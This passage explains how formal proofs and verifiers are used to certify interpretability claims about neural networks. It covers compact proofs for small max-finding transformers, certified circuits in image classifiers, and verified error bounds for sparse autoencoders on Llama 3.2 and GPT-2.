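Exhaustive checks also quickly become impossible as sequence length and vocabulary grow. There are about 17 million sequences of four numbers from 0 to 63, which is few enough to check, but about $10^{56}$ sequences of 12 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000.

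### Turning an interpretation into a proof

A researcher who understands how a network works may be able to write a proof that covers many inputs at once. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 151 small transformers trained to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of sequences.

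Gross and colleagues concluded from the weights that each model's single attention head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4, so the 63 in the sequence 62, 62, 62, 63 gets only about 53% of the attention. That leaves the mechanism much less room for error than it has in a sequence such as 5, 12, 20, 63.

The simplest proof runs the model on every sequence. A shorter one uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. To show that the model is right on 10, 25, 40, 30, it is enough to check the simpler sequences that end in 30, have 40 as their largest number and contain at most one of the other two numbers. These few checks also cover many longer combinations. Even shorter proofs use more of the interpretation, for example by treating attention as depending only on the size of each number.

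| Proof | Accuracy it guarantees | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 99.92% | about 140 trillion |
| Check only the simpler sequences | 95.31% | about 34 million |
| Use more of the interpretation | 70.2% | about 2 million |
| The same, without one refinement | 34.9% | about 2 million |

The 95.31% proof takes about four million times less computation than running every sequence, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The next proof cuts the computation by another factor of 16, but the guaranteed accuracy drops by 25 points. The percentages fall in the lower rows because a proof has to count a sequence as wrong whenever it can't establish that the model gets it right, not because the models are less accurate.

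The refinement in the last row addresses the problem in the $x$ and $x^2$ example. When a proof bounds two terms separately, a number they share can take a different value in each. The refinement moves most of that number's effect into one term before bounding them, which doubled the guaranteed accuracy.

Gross and colleagues designed the calculation in each proof to give a valid lower limit for any weights, so a wrong interpretation can make the limit loose but can't make the proof false. A short proof with a tight limit is therefore evidence for the interpretation behind it. In one type of proof, the limit was generally tighter for models whose attention was closer to the simple form the proof assumed.

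However, the proofs establish average accuracy when all sequences are equally likely, so a guarantee of 95.31% doesn't rule out counterexamples to the claim that the model always finds the largest number.

Small errors also add up. To save more computation, Gross and colleagues tried simplifying each of several weight tables separately before multiplying them together. The proof couldn't rule out the errors lining up, so it had to assume that they combined in the worst way. The resulting limit on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. Small terms that usually cancel are a problem for search too, because an attacker has to find an input on which they line up.

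*Evaluating Explanations* uses such proofs to grade explanations, taking a tight limit as a sign of accuracy and a short proof as a sign of simplicity. A good explanation should improve the trade-off between tightness and length. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) reports that Wu and colleagues found an example of this in networks trained on mathematical group operations, where a more detailed explanation gave a tighter limit with a proof of the same length.

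Researchers had to write these proofs by hand for each model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* describes how a program could build them from a crosscoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but uses one list of features to reconstruct the activations of several layers. If $\varepsilon_l$ is the largest possible reconstruction error at layer $l$, then

$$\varepsilon_l \le K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + t_l$$

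Here $K_l$ is the largest factor by which layer $l$ can stretch the difference between two inputs, and $t_l$ is the new error that arises in that layer. If every $K_l$ is 3, every $t_l$ is 0.1 and the error starts at 0.1, the limit on the error grows to 0.4, 1.3 and 4.0 over the next three layers.

On a language model with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories, this method gave informative limits within a single layer of the type studied but not for the whole model. This is partly because many features affect each neuron, while the proof tracks only the strongest. On average, that feature accounted for 30% of the total size of the features' contributions to a neuron. A training penalty raised its share to 80% but also increased reconstruction error by about 20%. Such training makes the crosscoder easier to reason about but hasn't yet led to a useful guarantee for a complete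 language model.

### Certifying circuits in image networks

Hadad and colleagues prove claims about every input in a region, using the condition described in the opening section. To check whether a circuit stays close enough to the full network, they join the two into one larger network that feeds both the same image, and they fix the parts left out of the circuit at zero. A verifier called α,β-CROWN then checks whether any image in the region can make the two outputs differ by more than the tolerance. Joining the networks lets the verifier account for their shared input.

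A program finds the circuit by starting with the full network and trying to remove one part at a time. The ordinary version accepts a removal if the circuit still matches the network on three sample images. The certified version accepts a removal only if the verifier can prove that the two match throughout the regions around those images.

Hadad and colleagues tried both versions on four small vision networks, usually with 100 sets of images each. They then used the verifier to check the circuits from the ordinary version:

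| Network and task | Ordinary circuits that failed | Average size, ordinary and certified | Time to find a certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 53.5% | 16.5 and 19.2 filters | 50 minutes |
| Fully connected, digits (MNIST) | 80.8% | 12.6 and 15.8 neurons | 10 minutes |
| Convolutional, traffic signs (GTSRB) | 72.4% | 28.9 and 29.6 filters | 17 minutes |
| Convolutional, runway images (TaxiNet) | 90.5% | 5.8 and 6.8 filters | 3 minutes |

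Finding an ordinary circuit took less than a third of a second. The percentages exclude the 1% to 5% of checks that timed out before the verifier could decide, so the failures are cases where the circuit differs from the network by more than the tolerance.

The results depend heavily on the size of the region. In the digit network, each pixel could change by at most 0.01. With a limit of 0.005, only 54% of the ordinary circuits failed, but at 0.05 they all did. The certified circuits also grew, from about 15 neurons at the smallest limit to 29 at the largest. The network has only 34 neurons, counting its ten outputs, so an explanation that holds over the larger region has to include most of them.

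The failure rate also depends on the tolerance. In the digit network, 80.8% of the ordinary circuits failed when the circuit's score for the right class had to stay within 2 of the full network's score. When Hadad and colleagues required only that the right class keep at least half its original lead over the runner-up, 27% failed.

They also tested the choice of fixing the omitted parts at zero. They kept the images unchanged and let the omitted parts take any values they could have on nearby images. Between 37% and 67% of the ordinary circuits failed this test, depending on the network and on whether the program had used zeros or averages to find them. For the photograph network, 31% of the checks ran out of time, so its figures are less certain.

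Given these failure rates, agreement on three images is poor evidence of agreement on nearby inputs. The rates don't measure how much a proof adds to a good search, because the ordinary version never searched the regions. A gradient attack might have found many of the same failures in seconds. The verifier clearly adds something for the certified circuits, because no search could have established that they match the network throughout the regions.

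### Bounds for language model features

Ladner and Althoff used a search and a verifier together on language models to bound the mismatch between a sparse autoencoder or transcoder and the part of the model it represents. For a sparse autoencoder, the mismatch is the difference between the original and rebuilt activations. The bound applies within the smallest box that contains the activations from a set of reworded sentences.

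To find an upper bound on the mismatch, a program starts with a large limit and uses the verifier to try to prove that the mismatch never exceeds it. The program halves the limit after each success and doubles it after each failure, then narrows the range between a limit that was proved and one that wasn't.

The gap widens as the box grows. These are the median results for the sparse autoencoder at layer 1 of Llama 3.2 1B:

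| Rewording | Mismatch found by search | Limit proved |
|---|---|---|
| One word replaced by a synonym | 0.055 | 0.225 |
| All earlier content words replaced | 0.097 | 0.727 |
| Sentence rewritten by a language model | 0.187 | 1.935 |

With a tolerance of 0.5, a typical sentence with one synonym would pass. The result for a typical rewritten sentence would be undecided, because the proved limit is about ten times the mismatch found.

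This is partly because this autoencoder keeps only its 32 highest-scoring features. With one synonym, the verifier couldn't determine which of 5,336 features, out of 131,072, would be kept. With a rewritten sentence, that number rose to 131,037.

Ladner and Althoff then retrained a GPT-2 autoencoder with a penalty on the size of the set of errors that the verifier's calculation couldn't rule out. This cut the proved limit at layer 6 by about 90%. Attacks also became less effective, so the autoencoder had become more accurate on these inputs as well as easier to verify.

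The limit was still large, with a median of about 50 for a single activation, although the box typically allowed each activation to move by no more than 0.7. The improvement depended on the size of the box. The median limit fell from 320 to 95 when every activation could move by 0.1, but rose from 11 to 30 when they could move by only 0.01. Retraining made the autoencoder somewhat less accurate on the original sentences, which probably outweighed the benefit in such a small box.

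A smaller mismatch didn't make the features much more stable. Of the 20 strongest features on the original sentence, only two or three were guaranteed to stay in the top 20 throughout the box. The other 17 or 18 may also stay there, but the verifier couldn't prove it for any of them.

The guarantee is so weak because the verifier considers each feature's scores separately. It calculates the highest and lowest score each feature can have in the box, and guarantees a feature's place in the top 20 only if fewer than 20 others could score as high as that feature's lowest score. Each range is exact, but the scores all depend on the same activations. If two features always rise and fall together, one may never overtake the other even though their ranges overlap.

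Ladner and Althoff suggest that GPT-2 is partly responsible, since its predictions often change when someone replaces a word with a synonym. That is plausible, but the loose guarantee could also explain much of the result. The retrained autoencoder had an average of only 14 active features on an original sentence, so its top 20 usually included several inactive ones, and losing one of those wouldn't change anyone's interpretation.

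### Why search remains the usual test for large models

Verifying one layer for one sentence took a median of about 1.4 minutes on a laptop, so a proof about a single layer of a small language model is practical. Joining the layers together is difficult because each layer's limit includes combinations of activations that can't occur, and the next layer's limit has to cover all of them. After several layers, the limit may be too loose to be useful.

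Ladner and Althoff propose verifying each layer separately, then checking that all of a layer's possible outputs lie inside the box of inputs verified for the next layer. For layer 6 of GPT-2, the box was about five times too small. Enlarging it would loosen the limit for that layer and could require larger boxes in later layers.

A search doesn't have this problem because it runs the whole model on actual inputs. The compute it needs is roughly that of one run multiplied by the number of attempts, so researchers can use it on any model they can run many times. It can also work directly on text. When a search succeeds, the researcher gets an input to study, whereas a verifier that runs out of time provides neither a proof nor an example.

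Even on a large model, researchers can combine search with proof. If a verifier has proved a claim about one layer for all activations within set ranges, researchers can search for text that produces activations outside those ranges. The proof doesn't cover such text, so a search for larger errors can start there, though the text isn't a counterexample on its own.
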